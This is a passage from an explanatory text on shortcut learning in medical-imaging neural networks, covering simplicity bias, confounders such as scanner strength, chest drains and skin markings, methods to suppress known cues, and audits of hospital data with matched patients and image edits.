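Shah and colleagues also built numerical data in which they could define a cue's simplicity exactly, by the number of thresholds needed to separate the two classes. The simple cue needs one threshold, while each harder cue needs four because the classes alternate in five bands along its scale. Even with 249 harder cues and one simple cue, each sufficient on its own, the networks used only the simple one.

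### An easy cue can beat a more reliable one

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained two kinds of network on images in which two of these properties always matched the label, then checked how well a simple classifier could read each property from the hidden layers. Colour was easier to read than shape when those two predicted the label, and shape was easier to read than texture. Untrained networks with random weights already showed the same order, so it comes partly from the design of the network. The order isn't universal, since Hermann and Lampinen cite earlier work in which networks trained on everyday photographs relied more on texture than on shape.

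In a second experiment, the easy cue was less reliable than the hard one. Each input had 32 binary digits. A weighted sum of the first 16 gave the easy cue, while the hard cue required a non-linear combination of the other 16. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of cases. The network already relied more on the easy cue when that cue matched the label in only 80% of cases. The experiment was small, with 256 training examples and five runs per setting.

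Shah and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which the easy cue was right 95% of the time and each of the harder cues was always right. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data, and shuffling the easy cue reduced this to 50%. Networks retrained without the easy cue reached 100%. The original networks had fitted 98% to 99.9% of the training examples, more than the easy cue can explain, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples where the easy cue was wrong instead of learning a harder cue.

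Training settled on the shortcut even though a harder cue would have scored better on held-out data, so this failure is neither underspecified nor structural in D'Amour and colleagues' sense. A hospital could therefore have enough data to favour the disease evidence and still get a model that relies on the token.

### How an easy cue slows the learning of a hard one

Part of the explanation is in the training rule. With the cross-entropy loss, each step changes the readout weight $v_j$ of a hidden unit in proportion to

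$$\frac1n\sum_k (y_k-p_k)\,h_{jk}$$

where $h_{jk}$ is the unit's value for image $k$ and $y_k-p_k$ is the error of the current prediction. Suppose one hidden unit already responds strongly to the metal token and another responds weakly to a cloudy lung. At the start, the network gives every patient a probability of about 0.5, so the error for a patient with pneumonia is 0.5. The token's weight grows faster because its unit responds more strongly. Once the token has raised the predicted probability to 0.98, the error is 0.02, and the push on the lung unit's weight is 25 times smaller than at the start. The same error also scales the changes to earlier layers, so the lung detector itself improves more slowly.

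A network may also be slow to start learning a hard cue. For example, suppose a cue has three bands, with healthy patients at 0 and sick patients split equally between −1 and +1. Raising the weight on this cue improves predictions for the sick patients at +1 but worsens them equally for those at −1, so at first the two effects cancel.

Shah and colleagues proved that when a network with one hidden layer has both a simple cue and a three-band cue available, its weights on the simple cue end up roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the three-band cue, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 10,000 inputs, that factor is about 100. The weights on the three-band cue hardly move from their random starting values. The proof uses a loss that becomes zero for an example once the network classifies it by a wide enough margin, after which the example no longer contributes to learning.

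Images that contradict the easy cue discourage a network from relying on it. If a pneumonia patient's image has no token, a network that relies on the token makes a large error, and training to reduce that error pushes it to use the lung. A stronger planted correlation weakens this effect because it leaves fewer such images. But a large network can also memorise these images instead of learning to use the lung.

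Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, separated the effects of difficulty and learning order. They trained networks to output an easy cue and a hard cue separately, so the networks needed both. The easy cue was the value of one input, and the hard cue was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy cue accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard cue first narrowed this gap. The gap disappeared when the researchers also counted every pattern of the four inputs as part of the hard cue. Learning order and the number of ways to encode a cue therefore both affect how much of the variation it accounts for.

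The experiment shows that a cue can dominate a hidden layer without being any more important to the network's task. Because these networks had to output both cues, we can't tell which one a diagnostic network would rely on.

### Scanner strength and other cues in breast MRI

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) planted most of their cues by choosing patients instead of editing images. They used MRI scans of more than 900 breast-cancer patients from one university hospital, and trained networks to detect whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour. In one experiment, all the training and validation slices with tumours came from scanners with a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla, and all those without tumours came from 3-tesla scanners. The test patients were a random sample. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50, one of the two network designs.

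| Planted cue | Validation data with the same cue | Random test patients |
|---|---|---|
| None (three training sets of different sizes) | 71–76% | 77–82% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70% | 74% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopausal status | 85% | 71% |
| Magnetic field strength | 99% | 52% |
| Image upside down or not | 100% | 52% |

Won and colleagues repeated the last two experiments ten times with different patients and got the same result. They say that a person can't tell 1.5-tesla images from 3-tesla ones by eye. A radiologist reviewing the training images would therefore have no reason to suspect field strength as a confounder, even though a model can base its prediction entirely on it instead of on the tumour.

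The patient characteristics had a weaker effect. A scan may show little sign of whether a patient will later have surgery. Part of the drop for ethnicity may come from the smaller training set of 4,974 images, compared with at least 6,490 for the networks without a planted cue. In every experiment, the cue matched the label in all the training images, so no exceptions pushed the network to use the tumour instead.

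### Methods for suppressing a known cue

If researchers know the cue, they can change the training to suppress the model's reliance on it. The simplest method is to give more weight to images with rare combinations of cue and label, as described earlier. Showing those images more often, which is called rebalancing, has a similar effect.

Retraining the last layer leaves the hidden factors unchanged and fits a new readout on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. This can work only if the network has already learned the disease evidence but gives it too little weight.

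Adversarial removal trains a second classifier to predict the confounder from the hidden factors. It also trains the main network so that the diagnosis is easy to predict from those factors and the confounder is hard to predict.

Another approach separates the hidden factors into two subspaces, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the confounder, and penalizes statistical dependence between them. Researchers can measure that dependence, for example, by checking whether images that are far apart in one subspace are also far apart in the other (distance correlation), or by training another network to estimate how much information the two share (mutual information).

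Contrastive training moves images with the same diagnosis closer together in the hidden layer and images with different diagnoses further apart. To suppress a cue, it gives the most weight to pairs that share a diagnosis but differ in the cue, such as two X-rays of a collapsed lung, one with a chest tube and one without.

### Pleural effusion, drusen and a 95% correlation

Müller and Berens, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of these methods on the same data. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays from the public dataset CheXpert. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. Another task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina), with an artificial noise pattern as the confounder. The reversed test sets consisted mostly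 of combinations that were rare in training, such as women with an effusion. The table gives the AUC.

| Training method | Effusion, original test | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial removal | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Adversarial removal and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Subspaces, distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
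| Subspaces, distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Subspaces, mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

With ordinary training, the effusion model did slightly worse than chance on the reversed test. Rebalancing alone recovered nearly all of the loss. Adding subspaces with distance correlation raised the AUC by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The combination helped more with drusen, reaching an AUC of 0.98 compared with 0.90 for rebalancing alone, although the rebalanced models varied a lot (standard deviation 0.09). The paper's conclusion that combining methods works better than rebalancing alone therefore depends mainly on the retinal data.

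Some methods failed. Without rebalancing, distance correlation barely improved the reversed effusion score. A third measure of dependence, maximum mean discrepancy, gave an AUC of 0.49 on the reversed test and lowered the AUC on the original test to 0.74.

A likely reason is that the penalty conflicts with the diagnosis. If 95% of the training images are men with an effusion or women without one, a network that detects effusion perfectly also predicts sex correctly 95% of the time. Penalising all information about sex then penalises the disease evidence too. Rebalancing removes the conflict, which would explain why it helped distance correlation so much. The conflict can't be the whole explanation, since the mutual-information method worked well without rebalancing. That method took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with two for rebalancing.

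Müller and Berens also tested whether a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the hidden factors the model used for effusion. It was right for 85% of images after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after rebalancing with distance correlation. Yet the two rebalanced models had almost the same AUC on the reversed test. As in Network B, information about a cue can remain inside a network without much effect on its output.

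How much the methods helped depended on how strongly the confounder correlated with the label. For drusen, they began to help when the two matched in about 90% of cases, but for effusion, some already helped at 70% to 85%. Müller and Berens justify their choice of 95% by citing a COVID-19 dataset in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Their networks had only four hidden factors in the last layer, two for each task, so a larger model might respond differently.

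### Chest tubes and rulers

In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested contrastive training on cues already in the images. They selected X-rays of collapsed lungs and X-rays without findings from CheXpert. About 98% of the collapsed-lung images showed a tube or other medical device, and about 98% of the images without findings showed no device. The test set had roughly equal numbers of images with and without a device for each diagnosis. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of diagnosis and cue.

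A simple classifier built on a pretrained medical image model had a worst-group accuracy of 35.6% and an AUC of 0.690. Giving more weight to the rare combinations again accounted for most of the improvement, raising accuracy to 71.0% and AUC to 0.888. Contrastive training raised them to 73.0% and 0.889.

Retraining the last layer reached 58.6%, and an earlier contrastive method reached 50.8%. The methods can't be ranked fairly from these figures, because Nadir and colleagues ran the competing methods on different networks, which had not been pretrained on medical images.

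The second medical dataset, ISIC 2020, contains photographs of skin lesions, some with a ruler in the picture. The simple classifier had an average accuracy of 98.2% but a worst-group accuracy of zero. These scores don't show that it relied on rulers, because only 115 of the 6,345 test images show malignant lesions, and a model that called every lesion benign would score the same. Contrastive training raised worst-group accuracy to 65.0%, against 58.6% for weighting, but lowered average accuracy to 80.3%. It also reduced the AUC slightly, from 0.863 to 0.848. The smallest test group has 27 images, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

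The researchers labelled only 40 images per dataset for the presence of a device or ruler, and a program labelled the remaining training images by their similarity to these. This worked well for medical devices (an AUC of 0.973) and less well for rulers (0.809). When the researchers deliberately made 20% of the estimated ruler labels wrong, worst-group accuracy with contrastive training fell to 54.7%, lower than weighting achieved with the uncorrupted labels.

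### Suppressing one cue and leaving the others

Forty labelled images are enough only if someone already suspects that the ruler is a cue. Adversarial removal, subspaces and the versions of weighting and contrastive training described above all require knowing which images contain the cue or confounder. An alternative, Just Train Twice, trains one model and then a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. This doesn't require naming the cue, but the first model may also get images wrong because they are ambiguous or mislabelled. In Nadir and colleagues' comparison, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 57.3% on the chest X-rays, again with a different pretrained network.

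The benchmarks also can't detect a cue that nobody has named. The reversed effusion test flips the association with sex and may leave others intact. If suppressing sex led a model to rely on a scanner trace that still matched the label in the test images, its score would improve, and the method would appear to have worked. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a model may switch to another shortcut, and say they set out to study one known shortcut rather than remove all shortcuts.

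Researchers have a record of the hospital for each image in the pneumonia data, so they could suppress information about the hospital instead of only the token. This would cover traces of the hospital they hadn't noticed. But if pneumonia is more common at one hospital, suppressing this information may also remove evidence of disease unless they balance the data. It wouldn't address differences within a hospital, such as the two makes of portable scanner at Mount Sinai.

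It is also unclear how far the preference for simple cues carries over to real images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies used partly artificial data because there was no general and rigorous definition of a feature. Counting thresholds measures simplicity for numerical bands, but nobody has an equivalent count for a faint opacity or scanner noise.

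*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a model's preference for simplicity can do harm even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if one group's images are more complex for the model than another's.

### Training models to differ and choosing later

Researchers can train several models that use different cues and decide later which to keep, instead of suppressing a named cue. Changing the random seed may not produce enough variety. Shah and colleagues combined independently trained networks, and the combination still ignored all the harder cues.

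Teney and colleagues therefore train models together and penalise each pair for responding to the same changes in an image. For models $f_1$ and $f_2$, the penalty is

$$\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_1(x),\,\nabla_x f_2(x)\big)$$

where each gradient $\nabla_x f(x)$ lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. The penalty is zero if the two lists are at right angles, for example because the models respond to different parts of the image. On its own, this mostly produces models that react to a few isolated pixels. A second penalty therefore keeps each model sensitive to the ways in which natural images vary, which the method estimates from unlabelled images.

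They tested this on collages of four small pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. A model trained in the ordinary way learned only the handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 99.8% when only the digit was informative and about 50% when only one of the other pictures was. Among eight models trained to differ from one another, the best one for each picture scored 96.5%, 85.1%, 61.1% and 62.1%. Further training and combining the models raised these figures to within 0.1 percentage points of the accuracy reached by training on each picture alone. But the unlabelled images used for the second penalty included the test images, in which the four pictures no longer matched one another. A hospital may not have comparable images, in which the disease appears without an unknown confounder or the confounder without the disease.

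Teney and colleagues also tried the method on microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. They kept a pretrained network's hidden factors fixed and trained 12 different classifiers to detect tumours from them. An ordinary classifier was 68.4% accurate on images from new hospitals, while the best of the 12 averaged 81.6%. The hidden factors already contained useful information that the ordinary classifier did not use, which supports the idea behind retraining the last layer.

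However, the researchers used the correct labels from the new hospitals to find the best of the 12. Accuracy at the training hospitals didn't show which model that was, and the best model for one set of new hospitals was typically not the best for another. A small labelled sample may be enough, since accuracy on fewer than 1,000 images from the new hospitals almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest. An expert could also inspect what each model relies on and choose the one whose cues make medical sense.

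A labelled sample helps only if the shortcut fails on it. If the new hospital also takes most of its X-rays of collapsed lungs after inserting a drainage tube, the model that relies on the tube could score higher on the sample.

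## Audits of hospital data for confounders

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which cue to test because they had planted it or chosen images that contained it. Confounders get into ordinary hospital data by accident. To find them, auditors compare groups of patients, photograph the same patient twice, or train a network to predict something the image shouldn't reveal.

### How a routine becomes a confounder

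*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used 23,602 hip X-rays taken on 12 machines at the Mount Sinai hospitals from 2008 to 2016. About 3% had a fracture label. The researchers extracted five facts about each patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and any recent fall) and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department, the technician and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

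A scanner can become a confounder when hospitals use it more often for patients with a particular condition. For example, if an elderly woman falls and her doctor suspects a fracture, the doctor may mark the order as a priority and the technician may use the emergency department's machine, while a younger man with chronic hip pain gets an appointment on a different machine. If this happens often enough, fractures become more common on one machine than on the other, and each machine leaves traces in its images. Portable scanners become confounders in the same way, because hospitals use them for patients who are too ill to move.

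The Mount Sinai records are consistent with this explanation. Of the 19 patient and hospital variables, 15 were associated with fracture across the whole dataset, and the other four were associated with it on at least one machine. A model that used only the hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for a model that used only the image. The images also contained information about all 19 variables. For example, a model could use them to tell the two most common scanners apart with an AUC of 1.00, and priority orders from others with an AUC of 0.79.

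Labels that don't match their images can make a confounder more useful to a network. Badgeley and colleagues used software to extract labels from radiologists' notes. The software counted a fracture anywhere in the image as positive and a note that didn't mention one as negative. But the radiologist often had several images and other information about the patient, so some X-rays with a fracture label may not show one. A network can't detect a fracture in such an X-ray, but it can still improve its score by using signs of which scanner took it.

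The strength of these associations may also depend on health policy. The fracture rate in the emergency department was 4% at Mount Sinai, compared with 12% in a similar dataset from Adelaide, Australia. Badgeley and colleagues suggest that the difference is partly because American emergency departments must evaluate everyone who arrives, including people with long-standing complaints who can't afford care elsewhere.

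### Matching patients with and without a fracture

To check whether their image model relied on these variables, the researchers changed the test set but not the model. For each of the 207 test X-rays with a fracture, they chose a fracture-free X-ray with recorded variables as similar as possible.

Suppose the model's score $s$ depends only on the recorded variables $z$, so that $s=g(z)$. If $z$ has the same distribution among patients with and without a fracture, then so does $s$, and the AUC is 0.5. A model that also responds to the fracture itself should have an AUC above 0.5.

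| Patients without a fracture | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the test set | 0.78 |
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The 95% interval for the last figure is 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than chance. An audit that matched only on age and sex would have missed the problem. Matching on symptoms also evened out the odds of a fracture between the two main scanners, as we'd expect if patients with different symptoms went to different scanners.

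Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model predicted fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. The evidence for this is strong, but the model had little chance of predicting fractures directly. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, and reduced the network's 2,048 hidden factors to the ten combinations that varied most between images before fitting a classifier to the fracture labels. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten combinations. A thin fracture line contributes little to the variation between whole X-rays, so these steps may have removed most of the information about it. The training set also had only 572 X-rays with fractures.

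The researchers repeated the audit on the Adelaide model, which Gale and colleagues had developed for the same diagnosis. Its AUC was 0.99 with both randomly chosen and matched comparison patients. It was trained on twice as many images, with partly hand-checked labels. A separate network cropped each X-ray to the hip joint, which was kept at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Cropping can remove the edges of the picture, where side markers often are. But the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier.

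Even a model that predicts well can mislead a doctor if it relies on facts the doctor already knows. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the image score and the five patient variables as independent evidence, and so counts some information twice. Combining them this way gave an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the patient variables together.

### Pneumothorax with and without a chest drain

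An auditor can divide the diseased patients into groups and score the model on each group, instead of selecting comparable patients. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues did this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), using a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test images by whether they showed a drain.

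The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Drains were present in 80% of the cases, so treated patients dominated the overall score. But a hospital would want the software for patients whose pneumothorax hasn't been treated yet, so 0.77 is the relevant figure. The three AUCs can't all have been calculated with the same images without pneumothorax, because the overall AUC would then be the weighted average of the other two, about 0.91.

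A simple formula shows how far the drain alone could take a model. If a cue is present in a share $p$ of the diseased images and a share $q$ of the others, a rule that uses only this cue has

$$\text{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{p-q}{2}$$

Here $p$ is 0.80. If, say, 5% of the other X-rays also showed a drain, the rule would reach 0.875, about as good as the network. But the network can't only be detecting drains, because then it would do no better than chance on cases without a drain.

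The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't prove that the network used the drain, because untreated pneumothoraces may also be smaller and harder to see. The same paper reports other gaps that have no obvious confounder. The Adelaide hip model, which did well in the matching audit, detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A network that detects abnormal bones and joints had an AUC of 0.98 for images with metal hardware and 0.76 for worn joints, whose signs are subtle and whose labels missed 40% of cases. A better test would use patients who have a drain for a reason other than pneumothorax.

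### The same mole with and without ink

Researchers studying skin lesions can add the suspected cue to the patient's skin. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Julia Winkler and colleagues at the University of Heidelberg tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without surgical pen marks. They also cropped the photographs to remove the ink.

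| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Benign moles correctly cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles when they had no ink beside them and 58 when they did. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis* (2019), the average melanoma probability for the benign moles rose from 0.16 to 0.54.

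This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a difference between groups of patients would be. Drawing next to a mole doesn't make it more dangerous, so the ink almost certainly caused the rise in the score. Winkler and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to respond to ink because markings were common around melanomas in the training images, but they did not test this.

The AUC hardly reflects the damage because it depends only on the order of the scores. Ink mostly preserved that order, since it raised the scores of melanomas and benign moles alike. But the doctor sees many more moles above the threshold for concern. Cropped photographs also gave better results than the original photographs without ink. Other things around the lesion may have affected the score, or it may have helped that the lesion filled more of the picture.

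For many confounders in radiology, this design is impractical. Nobody can insert a chest drain into a healthy person to test a network.

### Beer, refried beans and knee X-rays

Epidemiologists use negative controls to look for confounding. They repeat an analysis with an outcome that the supposed cause can't plausibly affect. If an association still appears, something else is probably producing it.

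In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did something similar with knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease. They trained networks to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that they used more than 25,000 X-rays. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. These scores are modest, but even 0.63 needs an explanation because eating beans leaves no visible sign in the knee.

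One likely route runs through the clinics that took the X-rays. In a related study of the same data, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, trained a network that named the clinical centre with over 95% accuracy. They also found that the centres' patients differed in their demographics and outcomes. If people eat differently in different places, a network can predict diet from traces of the equipment:

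$$\text{traces in the X-ray}\leftarrow\text{clinical centre}\rightarrow\text{diet}$$

The researchers tried to remove the effects of variables such as the centre and the machine's manufacturer, but had little success because the networks then used other patterns. This makes sense if many traces carry overlapping information. In the pneumonia study, covering the metal token would not have hidden which hospital took the X-ray. The networks may also use traces of the date, since they could learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and both patients and equipment change over time.

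Beer may not be a perfect negative control. Men and women differ on average in how much they drink and in bone size, so part of the 0.73 could come from anatomy instead of equipment. The same could be true of beans if diet varies with age or weight.

A negative control shows that a network can predict an unrelated outcome from confounders in the image. It doesn't show that a network trained to detect arthritis relies on the same confounders, and Health Imaging quotes the researchers saying so. Unlike the bean network, which has only confounders to learn from, the arthritis network can learn from evidence of disease. The experiment is most useful as a warning about new discoveries. If someone claims that a network can detect a previously unknown sign of disease in knee X-rays, an AUC of 0.7 is poor evidence, because a network also reached that AUC when predicting beer consumption.

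### An attribute that radiologists can't see

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three collections of more than 220,000 chest X-rays each. Networks trained on one collection and tested on another reached AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98. Race can be a confounder if, for example, unequal access to care affects who gets a diagnosis, and a radiologist reviewing the images wouldn't notice this confounder.

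Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations for how networks predict a patient's race from medical images. A model given only body mass index reached an AUC of 0.55, and one given only recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the images, which include bone, left the AUC for identifying Black patients at about 0.95. Networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital location still predicted race well. In most cases, one ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole. The networks could still predict race when the researchers filtered some images so heavily that their radiologists could no longer recognise them as X-rays. None of these tests identified the source of the information, so nobody can remove it by covering part of the image.

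Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, got a different result with ultrasound videos of the heart. A network trained at Stanford predicted race with AUCs of only 0.63 to 0.71 at another medical centre. The researchers varied the share of men among the White and non-White patients in the training data. When the shares were equal, the AUC for race was 0.57. As the imbalance approached 100%, the AUC for race approached 0.84, the AUC for predicting sex. Age imbalance had a similar effect. A network can therefore appear to recognise race when it is detecting something else that is correlated with race in that dataset.

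This probably doesn't explain the chest X-ray results. Predictions from the recorded confounders reached only 0.65, and the image networks did far better, even on other hospitals' images. An unrecorded confounder would have to be strong and similar in all three collections. But Gichoya and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they write that models appear to use their ability to predict race to produce different outcomes for different groups. They trained networks to predict race, and rely on earlier reports for evidence that diagnostic networks perform unequally.

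### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images, and build diagnostic tools on its hidden factors. If those factors identify the hospital where an image was taken, every tool built on them can use that information.

In radiology, hidden factors can be used to identify where an image came from, to some extent. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on such factors correctly identified the scanner's manufacturer, out of 15, for 85.7% of chest X-rays. Always guessing the most common manufacturer would be right for 31.9%. The classifier correctly identified the institution, out of 37, for 46.6%, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common one.

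In pathology, people can sometimes see differences between hospitals' images. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue with dyes before scanning them, and the colours vary with each laboratory's methods. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows samples of the same kinds of tissue side by side, and those from one hospital are markedly more purple than those from another.

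*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested how much this matters in ten models. For each image, the study found the images with the most similar hidden factors and checked whether they shared its cancer type or its medical centre. In every model except Virchow2, the centre had more influence than the cancer type on which images were among the 200 nearest. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a later benchmark, PathoROB, which covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), the problem persisted across the 20 models tested with PathoROB.

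The results for soft-tissue tumours are more encouraging. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, some foundation models grouped slides more by biology than by stain or scanner, but the best models still lost 6–10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. Adding a small number of such slides to the classifier's training data recovered much of the loss.

A signature becomes a confounder when it correlates with the label. *AI-Based Prognostic Risk Stratification of Adult-Type Diffuse Glioma Patients from H&E-Stained Slides* describes a probable case in models that predict brain tumour patients' survival. Every foundation model in the study placed one institution's slides in a tight cluster, and most patients in that cluster got a low-risk prediction. The staining of these slides differed clearly from the rest, and the researchers consider this the most likely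 reason for the cluster. The institution's patients were in both the training and held-out data, so testing on the held-out data could not reveal the problem. These patients may really have lived longer, but a model that relied on the stain would still make mistakes at another hospital with similar colours and sicker patients.

Software for detecting such information can raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 detection methods to hidden factors from chest X-ray images. On CheXpert, six to eight methods found information about the patient's sex, depending on the model. But three of the 13 gave a positive result every time on artificial data with no difference between the groups. Without those three, the count falls to three to five out of ten.

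### Confounders missing from the records

Matching and stratifying can control only for variables that someone has recorded or can label. At Mount Sinai, the image files contained hundreds of fields that Badgeley and colleagues didn't use, such as table height, and about a third of the X-rays had no recorded department. The largest public collections at the time had no information about scanner settings or hospital routines. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that some failures come from properties of the image signal that no clinical log contains. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups in which a model fails may not match the groups a hospital records.

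A high AUC after matching therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, but the earlier formula shows how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be. A yes-or-no confounder could produce the Adelaide model's AUC of 0.99 by itself only if it were present in at least 98% of the fracture images and at most 2% of the others. A scanner setting is very unlikely to differ that much between the two groups. An AUC of 0.78 requires a difference of only 56 percentage points between the groups, and several weaker confounders could produce it together.

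A low AUC after matching can also mislead, because matching can remove evidence of disease. Suppose an X-ray machine automatically raises the radiation dose when the chest absorbs more of the beam, which happens when there is fluid around the lungs. If 80% of patients with fluid and 20% of the others get a high dose, a model that judges only how much the chest absorbs has an AUC of 0.80. Part of the absorption it measures comes from the fluid itself. If an auditor matches patients on dose, the patients without fluid will have equally absorbent chests, perhaps because they are heavier. The AUC then drops to 0.5, as it would for a model that relied on a confounder. Auditors should be wary of matching on anything the disease could have changed. This may include a doctor's priority mark, depending on what the doctor saw before ordering the X-ray.

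Some methods search for groups that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the pneumothorax cases into clusters by their hidden factors and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains were present in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error cluster, so the method could have led an auditor to the drain without any drain labels. It failed on the bone images, where the two clusters contained similar shares of metal hardware and worn joints. Even when the method works, a person has to look at the clusters and recognise what the images in each have in common, which is easy for a tube but much harder for scanner noise.

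*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* raises the further objection that training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, so clusters of hidden factors may not show it. This can happen, but simple classifiers can identify scanners, which suggests that much of the variation survives.

An auditor can also match patients on a stand-in for a confounder, such as centre and year. If a centre changed its software in 2014, comparing patients from the same centre and year removes most of the change's effect on the images, even if nobody recorded the change. This does not remove differences between wards or shifts within a year, and each group must include patients with and without the disease.

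Scanning the same material again tests the effect of unrecorded settings more directly, because a different scanner changes all of them at once while the disease stays the same. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) used a dataset from several scanners and found that foundation models still showed scanner bias. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides in which the AUC stayed largely stable across scanners but the calibration shifted. A patient's predicted risk could then depend on the scanner even if the ranking of patients by risk didn't. Rescanning a slide costs little, but a second chest X-ray would expose the patient to more radiation, and neither can reveal a confounder introduced earlier by the choice of which patients to examine.

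## Changing the image and watching the prediction

Winkler and colleagues had to draw on patients' skin to test a network's response to ink. Editing the image file is often easier, as with the swapped side markers in COVID-19 X-rays. If an edit changes only one cue and the prediction changes, the model uses that cue.

An unchanged prediction is harder to interpret, because the network may still use the cue that was removed. Suppose a network predicts pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a cloudy lung, a metal token or both. Erasing the token from the image of a patient with a cloudy lung doesn't change the prediction, but adding a token to a healthy patient's image changes it to pneumonia. Researchers therefore need to test both removing a cue and inserting it.

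### Coloured patches beside a mole

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, did both with photographs of skin lesions from a public archive. A coloured calibration patch appeared in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. After training a standard classifier on these images, the researchers removed patches from benign test images by inpainting, in which a second network fills a hole with plausible skin. They also pasted patches into images of malignant lesions. Their main measure was the average change in the predicted probability $f$ between each original image $x_k$ and its edited version $x_k'$:

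$$\Delta=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|f(x_k')-f(x_k)\big|$$

Almost any edit changes a prediction slightly, and these changes can't cancel out because $\Delta$ uses absolute values. $\Delta$ is therefore informative only when compared with the result of a control edit of similar size that leaves the cue alone. As a control for removal, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of images that had no patch. As a control for insertion, they inpainted the area that the pasted patch would have covered. Most predictions hardly changed in either control.

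Removing the patches raised the predicted probability of cancer by 0.27 on average, and the share of these benign lesions that the classifier correctly identified as benign fell from 99.9% to 78.8%. Inserting patches had a larger effect, with the share of malignant lesions detected falling from 88.6% to 19.1%. Removal may have had a smaller effect partly because many of the benign lesions still looked benign without the patch.

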